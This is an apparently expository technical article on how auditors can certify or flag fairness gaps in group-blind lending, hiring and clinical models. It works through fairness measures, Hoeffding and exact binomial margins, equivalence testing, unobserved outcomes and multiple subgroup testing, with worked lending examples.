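# Certifying fairness claims about AI systems that cannot see group membership: what finite-sample, distribution-free guarantees can show

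## Fairness claims, group-blind models and finite-sample guarantees

A group-blind model makes decisions about people without receiving their race, sex or other protected attributes. Lenders and employers use such models, often because the law forbids them to decide by group. A group-blind model can still produce different outcomes for different groups, so a developer, regulator or outside auditor may want evidence for a specific claim, for instance that the approval rates of two groups differ by at most five percentage points. Statisticians have developed procedures that support claims like this from a moderate number of records, without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Many of these procedures come from Neyman-Pearson classification and conformal prediction. Neyman-Pearson classification sets a decision threshold so that one kind of error stays below a chosen rate. Conformal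 prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

Take a lender whose scoring model uses income, debts and repayment history and approves everyone above a cut-off. The model never receives the applicant's group. An auditor obtains an audit sample, meaning records that played no part in training: 1,000 applicants from group a and 1,000 from group b, each with the model's decision, the person's group and whether the person would repay. In group a, 700 people would repay, and the model approves 560 of them along with 60 of the 300 who would default. In group b, 500 would repay, and the model approves 375 of them along with 100 of the 500 who would default. (The example is generous to the auditor. A real lender sees repayment only from the people it approves.)

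### Four measures

Let A denote the group, Y = 1 a person who would repay, and Ŷ = 1 an approval. Each of the four common fairness measures compares a conditional probability between the groups.

| Measure | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=b) | 62% against 47.5%, a gap of 14.5 points |
| Equality of opportunity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, A=b) | 80% against 75%, a gap of 5 points |
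| Predictive equality | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=0, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=0, A=b) | 20% against 20%, no gap |
| Equalized odds | Both of the two preceding equalities | Gaps of 5 points and 0, so the model falls short |

The same 2,000 decisions look unequal, slightly unequal or equal depending on the row of the table. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equality of opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 70% of group a and 50% of group b, failing demographic parity by 20 points without making a mistake. A careless lender could pass by choosing well in one group and approving the same share of the other at random. Equality of opportunity avoids both problems but relies on Y as a measure of merit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Classification*,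 a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that the recorded outcome may itself reflect past injustice, in which case equalizing rates with respect to it does little good.

Predictive equality suits decisions that harm the person. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, defined it for pretrial detention, where a false positive is a defendant held in jail who would have committed no violent crime. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) accordingly recommends predictive equality for firing and risk assessment, and equality of opportunity for hiring and admissions. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. But if the lender's engineers write Y = 1 for default and Ŷ = 1 for rejection, as credit-risk teams commonly do, predictive equality and equality of opportunity swap,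 and a certificate for "equal true positive rates" then concerns the people who default.

No real model can be expected to achieve exact equality, so a usable claim sets a tolerance τ, the largest gap it allows. Equality of opportunity within τ = 0.05, for example, means that the two groups' true positive rates differ by at most five percentage points. Some claims use a ratio instead. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman et al., 2014) bases its claim on the "80% rule" of US discrimination law, under which the lower approval rate should be at least four fifths of the higher. The example lender fails this test because its approval rates of 47.5% and 62% give a ratio of 0.77.

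### Why removing the attribute does not remove the gap

A gap between groups can arise even when a model neither uses nor infers the attribute, because the groups differ in the inputs. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated an employer who hires on years of work experience alone. Women in the simulation average 5 years and men 11, so the employer hires men at a much higher rate.

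The other route is redundant encoding, in which the remaining inputs together reveal the group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue is of little use alone, but a browsing history contains hundreds, and a model can combine them into an accurate guess. If some function g recovers the group exactly from the inputs x, then any rule f(x, group) makes the same decisions as f(x, g(x)), which is formally blind. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used, did not take race as an input. Yet Corbett-Davies and colleagues recount that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk.

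Hiding group membership from a model works when nothing else in the input reveals it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of language models scoring Japanese job applicants, female names raised scores by 0.139 points, and redacting the name cut that effect by 0.135. The male and female versions were otherwise word-for-word identical, so redaction left the models no way to tell them apart, but few real applicant pools are like this.

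However, leaked information about group membership does not prove a gap between groups. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a closing section on community work and interests. They asked nine open-weight language models to identify the applicant's ethnocultural background from each of the 620 résumés. The models succeeded 75.7% of the time on average, and every time when the cues were explicit. Yet when the models scored the résumés for a job, any difference between minority and Anglo candidates that was common across models was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Their shortlisting decisions were less informative because most of the models shortlisted everybody. The test format could also create a disparity. When models had to pick one of two candidates, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, which would look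 like severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared once ties were allowed. An audit therefore has to test the same form of decision that the system makes in use.

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) report a similar result for credit data in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*. They partly reconstructed gender from the other fields of 30,000 Taiwanese credit records, with an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their models for predicting default still came close to parity on the usual measures. They conclude that parity audits overlook a structural bias. That may be right if the objection is to using proxies at all, but the parity figures are the relevant evidence for a claim about gaps. A rule can produce an approval gap only if its inputs are statistically dependent on the group, but that dependence doesn't determine the size of the gap, which has to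 be measured.

A group-blind model can also benefit a group one would expect it to harm. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a race- and gender-blind US online lender, a close real-world counterpart of the running example. Across 79,251 loans, the lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. When Coots and colleagues rebuilt a blind risk model from the lender's variables, it underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Black borrowers and men therefore got better prices relative to their risk. None of the four measures in the table would have detected this, because it concerns how price relates to risk among people who already have loans.

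### Why models are blind, and who holds the labels

US discrimination law separates disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group without adequate justification. Lipton and colleagues describe the distinction for employment under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and Coots and colleagues find that courts read it into the two main fair-lending statutes. A lender that uses race in its model risks a disparate treatment claim, but leaving race out does not protect it from a disparate impact claim, which is one reason to measure gaps between groups. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, note that contracts can also rule out using the attribute at decision time. The attribute may also be unavailable for privacy reasons. Wang,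 Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, cite European data-protection law, which limits collecting data about ethnic origin, and many people's reluctance to disclose such information.

These reasons affect the model and the auditor differently, which leads to three arrangements. In the first, both have group labels. The model is then group-aware, meaning it receives the attribute as an input and may apply a different cut-off to each group. In the second, which matters most for group-blind systems, only the auditor has the labels. The lender's model decides without the attribute, and the auditor later matches its decisions to group labels from a survey, a personnel file or a separate database. Developers often work in a variant of this arrangement, where the training data include labels but the model receives none when it makes a decision. Hou and Zhang use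 "group-blind" in this sense, so a group-blind model may well have been trained using group labels.

In the remaining arrangement, nobody has the group labels. Coots and colleagues faced this problem because US law bars lenders from collecting these labels for most consumer loans. They used proxies instead, inferring race from surname and address, and gender from first name. Any error in these inferences affects the measured gap.

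### What a finite-sample, distribution-free guarantee promises

The example lender's measured gap in true positive rates is 5 points. Another sample of 2,000 applicants would have given a different figure, and a true gap of 2 points or of 8 could easily have produced this one. The auditor therefore needs a rule that accounts for sampling error. Under this rule, if the model's true gap exceeds τ, at most a fraction δ of the samples the auditor might have drawn would lead to a certificate. The failure probability δ is often set to 0.05. It describes the procedure, so a certificate does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular lender is fair. To keep failures within δ, the auditor certifies only when the measured gap is below τ by a safety margin m. A measured gap of 5 points can therefore never certify a tolerance of 5 points, but it does not show a violation either. To flag the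 model, the auditor needs evidence that the true gap exceeds τ, and many audits will end with neither a certificate nor a flag.

"Finite-sample" means the guarantee holds at the actual sample size. Much of the older theory is asymptotic: it guarantees a gap of at most τ plus a remainder that shrinks to zero as the data grow, but does not establish how large that remainder is at 1,000 records. It can be large. In simulations with 1,000 records, Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, found that a leading asymptotic method substantially exceeded its set tolerance. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because, they argue, a sample estimates the relevant probabilities very accurately when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the condition often fails. If group b supplies 5% of 2,000 applicants and half of those 100 would repay, its true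 positive rate is estimated from only 50 people, with a standard error of about six percentage points.

"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds whatever distribution the data come from. At least for a fixed model, this is a weaker claim than it sounds. Each repaying applicant from group b is approved for the loan with some unknown probability p. The number of approvals among 500 independent applicants then follows a binomial distribution, whether incomes are bell-shaped, skewed or clumped at the minimum wage, because the details of the applicants and the model affect that number only through p.

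These guarantees still depend on an assumption about sampling. Hou and Zhang require the records to be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. Li and colleagues require this within each combination of group and outcome. Conformal methods usually need only exchangeability, which means that reordering the records, including the future case, doesn't change their joint distribution. If 99 audited applicants and one new applicant are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, which is enough to support a guarantee. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but so are some dependent draws, such as names drawn from a hat without replacement, where each draw changes the odds for the next.

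Either version can fail for ordinary reasons. A recession changes who applies, and a sample of funded loans leaves out everyone the lender turned away. Coots and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to pricing, not approvals. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare a probability distribution to a fixed table from which one can draw rows forever without changing it, but a human population is not fixed in this way. A larger sample does not fix these problems, because m covers only chance variation in sampling.

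### Checking a model and building one

The literature often doesn't separate testing for unfairness from correcting it, though the two tasks need different mathematics. Feldman and colleagues put both "certifying" and "removing" in their title, and Hardt and colleagues use the same kind of data to construct a predictor and to test it.

In a check, the model is fixed before the auditor looks at the sample. Hardt and colleagues call all four of the measures above "oblivious", meaning they depend only on the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group. The auditor needs those three columns and can ignore the model's inputs and inner workings. Group-blindness therefore makes almost no difference to a check, provided the auditor has the labels. The counts 560 of 700 and 375 of 500 would support the same conclusion whether the lender's model was a ten-line scorecard or a neural network.

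Building or repairing a model is harder. Suppose the lender tries many versions of its rule on the 2,000 records and keeps one whose measured gap is small. The records have now helped to choose the rule, so the measured gap is likely to flatter it, and a margin calculated for one fixed model is no longer enough. Hou and Zhang deal with this by bounding the sampling error for every value of an adjustable parameter at once. Their algorithm then picks a value whose measured gap is below τ by that larger margin. The guarantee attaches to the algorithm's output: with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the finished classifier has a true gap of at most τ. (They write α where τ stands here.)

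Blindness matters a great deal when building a fair model. The FaiREE algorithm of Li and colleagues gives each group its own threshold, which a blind lender cannot do. Repairs to a blind model have to rely on inputs that correlate with the group. In a hiring simulation by Lipton and colleagues, a blind classifier trained to narrow the gap between men and women favored long hair, which had no bearing on the job. It rejected some short-haired women whom the original rule would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men. Such repairs generally reduce accuracy too.

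A lender can repair its model by any method, with or without a guarantee, and still have an auditor check the result. Once the model is frozen and the auditor draws fresh records, how the model was repaired does not affect the calculation.

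## Testing a fixed model when the auditor knows each person's group

Suppose the lender has frozen its model and the auditor has fresh records that include each applicant's group. The claim "the model is fair" is still too vague to test, so the auditor first picks a measure, here equality of opportunity, and a tolerance τ. The next choice, which statement the data must disprove, is easier to get wrong.

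### The null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement the auditor keeps unless the data contradict it. The test limits the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, usually to 5%. It does not limit the chance of keeping a false one, which can exceed 50% when the sample is small.

An auditor should rarely certify a model whose gap is too large. The null hypothesis therefore has to be that the gap is τ or more, and the auditor certifies the model only if the data reject that hypothesis. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply this rule to insurance premiums. They borrow it from drug regulation, where it is called equivalence testing and is used to show that two medicines act alike. This rule puts the burden of proof on the firm, which they consider right for a regulatory audit.

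Many fairness tests take "there is no gap" as the null hypothesis and treat a non-significant result as a sign of fairness. Suppose a lender approves 80% of qualified majority applicants and 70% of qualified minority applicants. With 880 qualified majority applicants and 120 qualified minority applicants in the sample, a standard 5% test misses this ten-point gap about a third of the time. With 950 and 50, it misses the gap more than half the time. An auditor who certified lenders based on non-significant results would therefore issue more certificates when there was less data, and a lender could improve its chances by supplying fewer records. Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a gap of a tenth of a percentage point becomes significant.

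*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes this mistake. It tests the hypothesis of zero disparity, and its certification algorithm returns "Model fairness certified" whenever the test fails to reject that hypothesis. The supplement includes a test with the correct null hypothesis for certification, that a disparity is at or above a threshold. Running this test once in each direction could support a certificate, but the paper presents it as a tool for flagging.

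*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the two starting points as an optimist's and a pessimist's. The optimist presumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist presumes it is unfair. The appropriate presumption depends on the task. An auditor who wants to flag a model should start with the optimist's hypothesis, that the gap is within τ, because an accusation of unfairness needs evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives an example from a small subgroup of the COMPAS data. The measured disparity alone would have suggested a violation, but the interval around it was too wide for the test to confirm one. Declining to flag the model was correct, but it did not establish whether the model was fair to that subgroup.

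An audit can end in what Huang and Hooker call Pass, if the confidence interval for the gap lies wholly inside the tolerance; Fail, if it lies wholly outside; or Insufficient Information, if it crosses the edge. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider a false certificate worse than a false flag because a flag usually leads someone to look again. They therefore hold certificates to a stricter standard when an audit covers many groups.

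### Who sets the tolerance

The threshold τ sets how much inequality is acceptable. No statistical argument yields it, and in practice a regulator, the firm or the researcher chooses it. Huang and Hooker take theirs from regulation: a 5% price gap from Colorado's draft insurance rules, and the 0.80 ratio familiar from employment law. They require a firm to meet both, which is sensible because a firm can meet one and fail the other. For example, approval rates of 10% and 6% differ by four points, but their ratio is 0.60.

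Firms also set their own tolerances. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited their company's product, which uses language models to recommend whether a health insurer should approve a treatment request or pass it to a human reviewer. They compared error rates between groups with a tolerance of five percentage points, which they describe as the smallest difference considered material in such work. But the system's overall error rate was about 6%, so a group with an error rate of 11%, nearly double, would be within the tolerance. For rare events, a claim about the ratio of error rates, or about a much smaller difference, is more meaningful.

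The choice of tolerance can determine whether an audit finds a violation. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) examined the same COMPAS disparity at tolerances of one and three points and found a violation only at the one-point tolerance.

Huang and Hooker want the tolerance, measure, sample and decision rule fixed before anyone sees the data. Fixing the measure is statistically necessary because an auditor who tries four measures and reports the best has run four tests. Fixing the tolerance is mostly a matter of honesty. If the auditor reports an upper limit on the gap, that limit is valid whatever τ anyone later compares it with, but a firm that announces its tolerance after seeing the limit has described its model without testing it.

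### A certificate from Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest certificate needs one inequality and a little arithmetic. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true positive rates in the two groups, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of qualified people in the sample. The auditor measures a rate in each group. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, states that a rate measured on n independent people misses the true rate by t or more with probability at most

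2 · exp(−2nt²).

The auditor has a total failure probability of δ to spend and gives half to each group. Setting the expression equal to δ/2 and solving for t gives

t = √(log(4/δ) / (2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The chance that at least one group's rate misses by more than its own t is at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ. This step is called a union bound, and it holds however the two errors are related. In all other cases, the measured gap differs from the true gap by at most the sum of the two errors, so the safety margin is

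m = √(log(4/δ) / (2n₁)) + √(log(4/δ) / (2n₂)).

The auditor certifies if the measured gap plus m is at most τ, and flags if the measured gap minus m is above τ.

The lender from the opening example approved 62% of group a and 47.5% of group b, with 1,000 applicants in each. At δ = 0.05 the margin is 9.4 points, so the true gap in approval rates is at least 5.1 points, and the auditor can flag a breach of a five-point tolerance for demographic parity. The five-point gap in true positive rates has a margin of 12.2 points, which permits neither a certificate nor a flag. Predictive equality fares no better even though the measured gap was exactly zero, because with 300 and 500 defaulters the margin is 15.2 points. (Each of these statements has its own 5% failure probability. To make all three together, the auditor would have to divide δ among them.)

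Unequal group sizes widen the margin. With 2,000 applicants, 12% of them from a minority and half of each group qualified, the auditor has 120 relevant records for the minority and 880 for the majority. At δ = 0.05, the minority contributes 0.135 to the margin and the majority 0.050, for a total of about 0.185. Even if the measured gap is just 0.02, the auditor can certify only that the true gap is below about 0.205.

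More majority applicants would hardly help, since even with an unlimited number of them the margin would still be 0.135. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore measures an audit's size by its smaller group, and the number of people required in that group grows with the inverse square of the desired margin. A margin of 0.05 requires about 3,500 qualified people per group. In this population, a simple random sample would need about 27,400 applicants to reach that margin. Sampling the two groups equally would reduce the total to about 14,000, and is valid because equality of opportunity depends on rates calculated separately for each group.

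A sample of 3,500 per group is only the minimum for a five-point tolerance, because at that size the margin equals τ and the model passes only if the measured gap is exactly zero. If both true rates are 80%, the auditor needs about 6,100 qualified people per group to give this equal model a 90% chance of being certified. Huang and Hooker give a formula for planning sample sizes from the variance in a pilot sample, but it accounts for only one edge of the tolerance band, so it is too optimistic for small samples. For the 120 and 880 above, it gives an equal model a 36% chance of passing a five-point test, but the interval is too wide to fit inside the band.

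### Exact intervals

Hoeffding's inequality allows for a true rate of 50%, where the measured rate varies most. The measured rate varies much less when the true rate is near 0 or 1, and the Clopper-Pearson interval accounts for this by using the binomial distribution itself. For k approvals among n people, its lower limit is the rate at which the probability of k or more approvals is δ/4, and its upper limit is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer is δ/4, so each group again uses δ/2. The interval is called "exact" because it uses no approximation, although its true failure probability is usually somewhat below the stated one.

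Suppose the lender approves 94 of the 120 qualified minority applicants and 707 of the 880 qualified majority applicants, a gap of 2.0 percentage points. The exact lower limit on the minority approval rate is 68.7%, and the exact upper limit on the majority rate is 83.3%. The largest gap consistent with both limits is 14.6 points, compared with 20.5 points from Hoeffding's inequality.

There is more to gain from the logic of the test. If the majority's true rate exceeds the minority's by more than τ, only sampling error in one direction can produce a false certificate, and the margin above also pays for the other direction. It also assumes that both groups have their worst luck at once. Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the difference between the two rates avoids both costs and gives

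m = √((1/n₁ + 1/n₂) · log(1/δ) / 2),

which is valid for certifying but not for flagging. For 120 and 880 people it equals 0.119. The same reasoning lets an auditor certify at δ = 0.05 with ordinary 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which bring the certified gap in the example down to 0.130.

The table gives margins at δ = 0.05. The column for exact intervals assumes that both measured rates are about 80%.

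| Qualified people in the two groups | Hoeffding, group by group | Exact intervals, group by group | Hoeffding on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 950 | 0.257 | 0.185 | 0.178 |
| 120 and 880 | 0.185 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| 500 and 700 | 0.122 | 0.076 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| 3,506 and 3,506 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

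Exact intervals help most when errors are rare. In Selvaraj and colleagues' audit of Anterior's system, for example, 6,505 cases had a recorded sex, and the error rates were 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. Even with equal numbers of women and men, the group-by-group Hoeffding margin would be 5.2 points, too wide to certify that the gap is within the audit's five-point tolerance. Exact intervals would bound the gap at about 2.4 points, well within the tolerance.

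Race was harder to test because there were only 920 cases. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.82 to 3.68 points, just inside the tolerance. The researchers still called the result inconclusive, because the test had little power and some intervals extended beyond the tolerance once they adjusted for the type of treatment and other patient characteristics. Low power alone would not invalidate an interval that lies within the tolerance, but their caution was justified because the interval was approximate. Exact intervals would allow a gap of about six points even if the 920 patients were evenly split between the groups.

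### What the calculation assumes

These derivations apply whether or not the model saw the protected attribute, because the only information they use about the model is counts of its decisions. Anterior's system is an intermediate case because it gets no separate demographic fields but reads clinical documents that may mention the patient's sex or race. The auditors did not have to establish how much the system inferred about these attributes.

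The calculation requires the model to be independent of the audit sample. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) studies the case where a developer measures the gap on the same data used to train or select the model. A small gap on that data carries over to the wider population only if there is a limit on how much information the model contains about those records. Limiting only its information about the protected attribute isn't enough. Fresh records meet the condition because the frozen model contains no information about them.

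A model is fixed only if its software and hardware settings are fixed too. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared audits of the same models run at different numerical precision. One model predicting employment had a gap between the sexes of 0.039, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.046, within the tolerance of 0.05. After the researchers compressed it to eight-bit arithmetic, a common way to save memory, the p-value of the equivalence test rose from 0.001 to 0.089 and the model no longer passed. Simple pass-or-fail verdicts were more stable. In one comparison, changing the precision reversed 6 of the 17 verdicts that sampling error had left in doubt and none of the 43 that the sample had settled. It is therefore safer to audit the exact version that will make the decisions.

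The records must also be independent of each other. The same work reports true positive rates by race for a hospital readmission model, with 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. The Hoeffding margin for those counts is 0.49, so almost no gap could be certified. Even that margin is too small, because the readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients, and repeat readmissions of the same patient are not independent records.

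### People the system refused

So far the auditor has known which applicants would repay. A real lender never observes this for the people it turned away. If an audit of equality of opportunity uses only applicants with known outcomes, it will measure a gap of zero whatever the model does, because all of those applicants were approved and the measured true positive rate is therefore 100% in both groups.

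To see how much the missing outcomes matter, let G be the number of approved applicants in a group who repaid, R the number refused, and q the unknown share of the refused who would have repaid. The true positive rate in the sample is

G / (G + R·q).

In the minority group above, suppose the lender also approved 24 of the 120 unqualified applicants, and so refused 122 people in total. The auditor sees 94 repaid loans and 24 defaults, but no outcomes for the 122 people refused. The true positive rate is 94/216, or 44%, if all 122 would have repaid, and 100% if none would have. The majority group has nearly the same range. The gap between the groups could therefore be as large as 56 points, even before allowing for sampling error, and a larger sample would not narrow this range.

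The auditor can still certify claims about the gap in approval rates, which require no outcome data, and about the gap in repayment rates among approved borrowers, which require only outcomes the lender already has. Neither is a substitute for equality of opportunity. Predictive equality has the same problem as equality of opportunity, because nobody knows how many refused applicants would have defaulted.

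Certifying a gap in true positive rates requires knowing what happens to a random sample of refused applicants. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) solves the same problem for search systems that keep some items and discard the rest. The auditor draws a random sample from the discarded items, has people label them, and uses the exact distribution of such draws to put an upper bound on how many relevant items the system missed. A lender could do the same by approving a random sample of the applicants its model rejects.

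Approving some refused applicants at random costs the lender money and still leaves uncertainty about the rest. If the lender approved 60 of the 122 refused minority applicants and 13 repaid, the exact interval for q would run from 11% to 36%. The group's true positive rate in the sample could then lie between 68% and 88%, and sampling only 240 minority applicants adds further uncertainty. The auditor has to divide δ among all these intervals. In pretrial detention, where the missing outcomes belong to people in jail, random release is much harder to justify than making a few risky loans.

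Without such an experiment, the auditor has to specify which people the certificate covers. Selvaraj and colleagues used only cases that a nurse had also reviewed, and they limit their claims to that population. They treated the nurse's decision as the correct answer, so their audit measures agreement with nurses and would miss any bias that the nurses and the system share.

### Methods that hold only in the limit

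The literature on auditing often uses "distribution-free" for methods whose guarantees are only asymptotic, unlike those of Hoeffding's inequality and exact intervals.

| Method | What a rejected null hypothesis shows | Holds at the actual sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding or Clopper-Pearson | Gap within τ, or gap above τ | Yes |
| Equivalence test of Huang and Hooker | Gap within τ | Only in the limit |
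| Bootstrap of Cherian and Candès | Either, depending on the version | Only in the limit |
| Empirical likelihood, Tang and colleagues, February 2026 | Main certification test: gap is not zero | Only in the limit |
| Tolerance-based test, Tang and colleagues, October 2026 | Gap above τ | Only in the limit |

The February paper, whose subtitle includes "Distribution-Free Certification and Flagging", uses empirical likelihood, which starts by giving each of the n records a weight of 1/n. To test a proposed disparity, the method changes the weights as little as possible until the weighted data show exactly that disparity. If the weights must change drastically, the proposed disparity is implausible. A theorem shows that the measure of change follows a chi-squared distribution as n goes to infinity, and the auditor uses that distribution to calculate the p-value. No version of the theorem bounds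 the error for a finite sample, such as 2,000 records.

In simulations, Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 artificial samples for each setting and counted how often a 95% confidence region contained the true disparities. With 2,000 records and two groups, it did so in about 95% of samples. With ten groups, the standard version fell to about 94% and a faster version to 91%, so the faster one failed to contain them in about 9% of samples instead of the stated 5%. By 8,000 records, both were close to 95%. One batch of simulations with ten groups and 4,000 records took about two seconds with the faster version and 50 minutes with the bootstrap, which re-estimates the disparity on thousands of resampled copies of the data. The bootstrap's regions contained the true disparities in only about 90% of samples with two groups, even with 8,000 records. That may reflect how the comparison was set up, because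 the bootstrap does approach its stated level in Cherian and Candès's own simulations.

The limit matters for very small groups. Suppose a sample contains 20 qualified minority applicants and the lender approved all of them. Every reweighting of those records gives an approval rate of 100%, so empirical likelihood rules out all other values, while the exact interval used above extends down to 80%. An exact method is always available for yes-or-no decisions, so empirical likelihood is more useful for quantities such as loan sizes or interest rates, which don't follow a binomial distribution.

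Cherian and Candès defend the large-sample approach, arguing that a finite-sample guarantee can only be conservative, while the error rate of their confidence bounds converges to exactly the chosen level. For the 94 of 120 and 707 of 880 above, a large-sample equivalence test would certify a gap below 0.086, whereas the best finite-sample limit was 0.130. But in one of their simulations, with a stated 10% chance of any false certificate, the actual rate was 14.5% at 100 records, 17% at 400 and 12.5% at 800, and it fell below 10% only at 1,600. An auditor whose certificate has legal weight may prefer the larger finite-sample limit, particularly when the smaller group has a few dozen members.

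Claims that adjust for other factors depend more on large-sample theory. Huang and Hooker use regression to compare premiums between areas of similar risk. The usual standard errors for this regression treat the model's price as partly random, but a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer, so the only randomness is in which customers the auditor drew. Across quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, correcting this changed standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6 in either direction. All 34 insurers failed the corrected test, with residents of mostly non-white areas paying $34 to $158 more a year at comparable risk. Huang and Hooker treat these results as an illustration because the data describe postal areas and rely on a proxy for the protected attribute.

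The October method builds the tolerance τ into its null hypothesis, which is that the disparity, in a direction chosen beforehand, lies between zero and τ. Its "violation certification" therefore means flagging a model for exceeding the tolerance, and a model that isn't flagged has not been certified as fair. The test sets its threshold for a disparity of exactly τ, the acceptable case that is hardest to tell from a violation. As the sample grows, the false-flag rate tends to 5% when the disparity equals τ and to zero when it is smaller. Two companion tests for early warning miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. With the paper's settings, the more sensitive one has a false-alarm rate of 12.6% at a disparity of τ, even in the large-sample limit. The paper leaves open how to build an equally sensitive screening test with the two hypotheses exchanged.

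Both papers apply their methods to COMPAS, where their assumptions cause problems. They compare precision, the share of people labelled high-risk who did reoffend. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, had found it to be 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The February paper reports a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points for the difference, based on 2,174 high-risk defendants. That interval extends about two points either side of its middle, which is roughly what one would expect if all 2,174 people belonged to one group and the other group's rate were known perfectly. Because both rates are estimated, the interval has to extend about four points either side even if the groups are equally large. It would then run from slightly below zero to about 8 points, so the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

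The October paper requires the error in the comparison rate to be negligible next to ordinary sampling error. Its COMPAS analysis breaks this condition by estimating that rate from the white defendants in the same data. It reports with 90% confidence that the difference is at least 2.51 points, and calls this a stronger certificate than the 1.87 points that Cherian and Candès obtained with a bootstrap that does re-estimate the comparison rate. Once the calculation includes the white group's sampling error, the lower limit falls to about 1.1 points at best at 90% confidence, and to 0.4 points at 95%. The violation that the paper reports at a one-point tolerance is then barely supported at 90% confidence and not supported at 95%.

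## Testing many subgroups at once

An auditor who compares men with women, and then Black applicants with white applicants, can miss a severe gap. Suppose the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, and a lender approves every Black man and every white woman but no Black women or white men. The lender approves half of the applicants of each sex and each race, so neither comparison shows a gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use a version of this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and also found similar violations in models trained on real data with standard methods.

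The obvious remedy is to test the intersections as well, but each extra test adds another chance of a false finding. If an auditor tests 48 groups at the 5% level and none of them has a gap, an average of 2.4 groups will still show a statistically significant one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is about 91%.

### A list of groups fixed in advance

The probability that an audit makes at least one false statement is its family-wise error rate. The union bound from the two-group calculation also controls this rate for a longer list. With K groups, the auditor gives each one a failure probability of δ/K, and Hoeffding's inequality then puts every group's measured rate within

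√(log(2K/δ) / (2n))

of its true rate, where n is the number of relevant people in that group. With probability at least 1 − δ all K statements hold at once, even if the groups overlap. The table gives this half-width at δ = 0.05.

| People in the group | 1 group tested | 48 groups | 1,000,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
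| 1,600 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Having small groups widens the intervals more than having many groups. Going from one group to 48 increases the half-width for a group of 100 from 0.14 to 0.19, because the half-width depends on the number of groups, K, only through a logarithm. A group of 25 on the same list has a half-width of 0.39, which is larger than for a group of 100 on a list of a million groups. These figures apply to single rates. To compare two groups, the auditor adds their half-widths, and the same 48 intervals cover all 1,128 possible pairs without further correction.

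Exact binomial intervals are narrower than Hoeffding's here too. If the lender approves 20 of the 25 people in a small group, the exact interval, corrected for 48 groups, runs from about 46% to 97%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit of 41% and no upper limit below 100%. As before, the gain is larger when errors are rare. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which certifies error rates for clinical decisions, includes a class of 42 cases with no errors. After a strict correction for multiple tests, the upper limit on that class's error rate is 21.6% from the binomial interval and 34.8% from Hoeffding's inequality.

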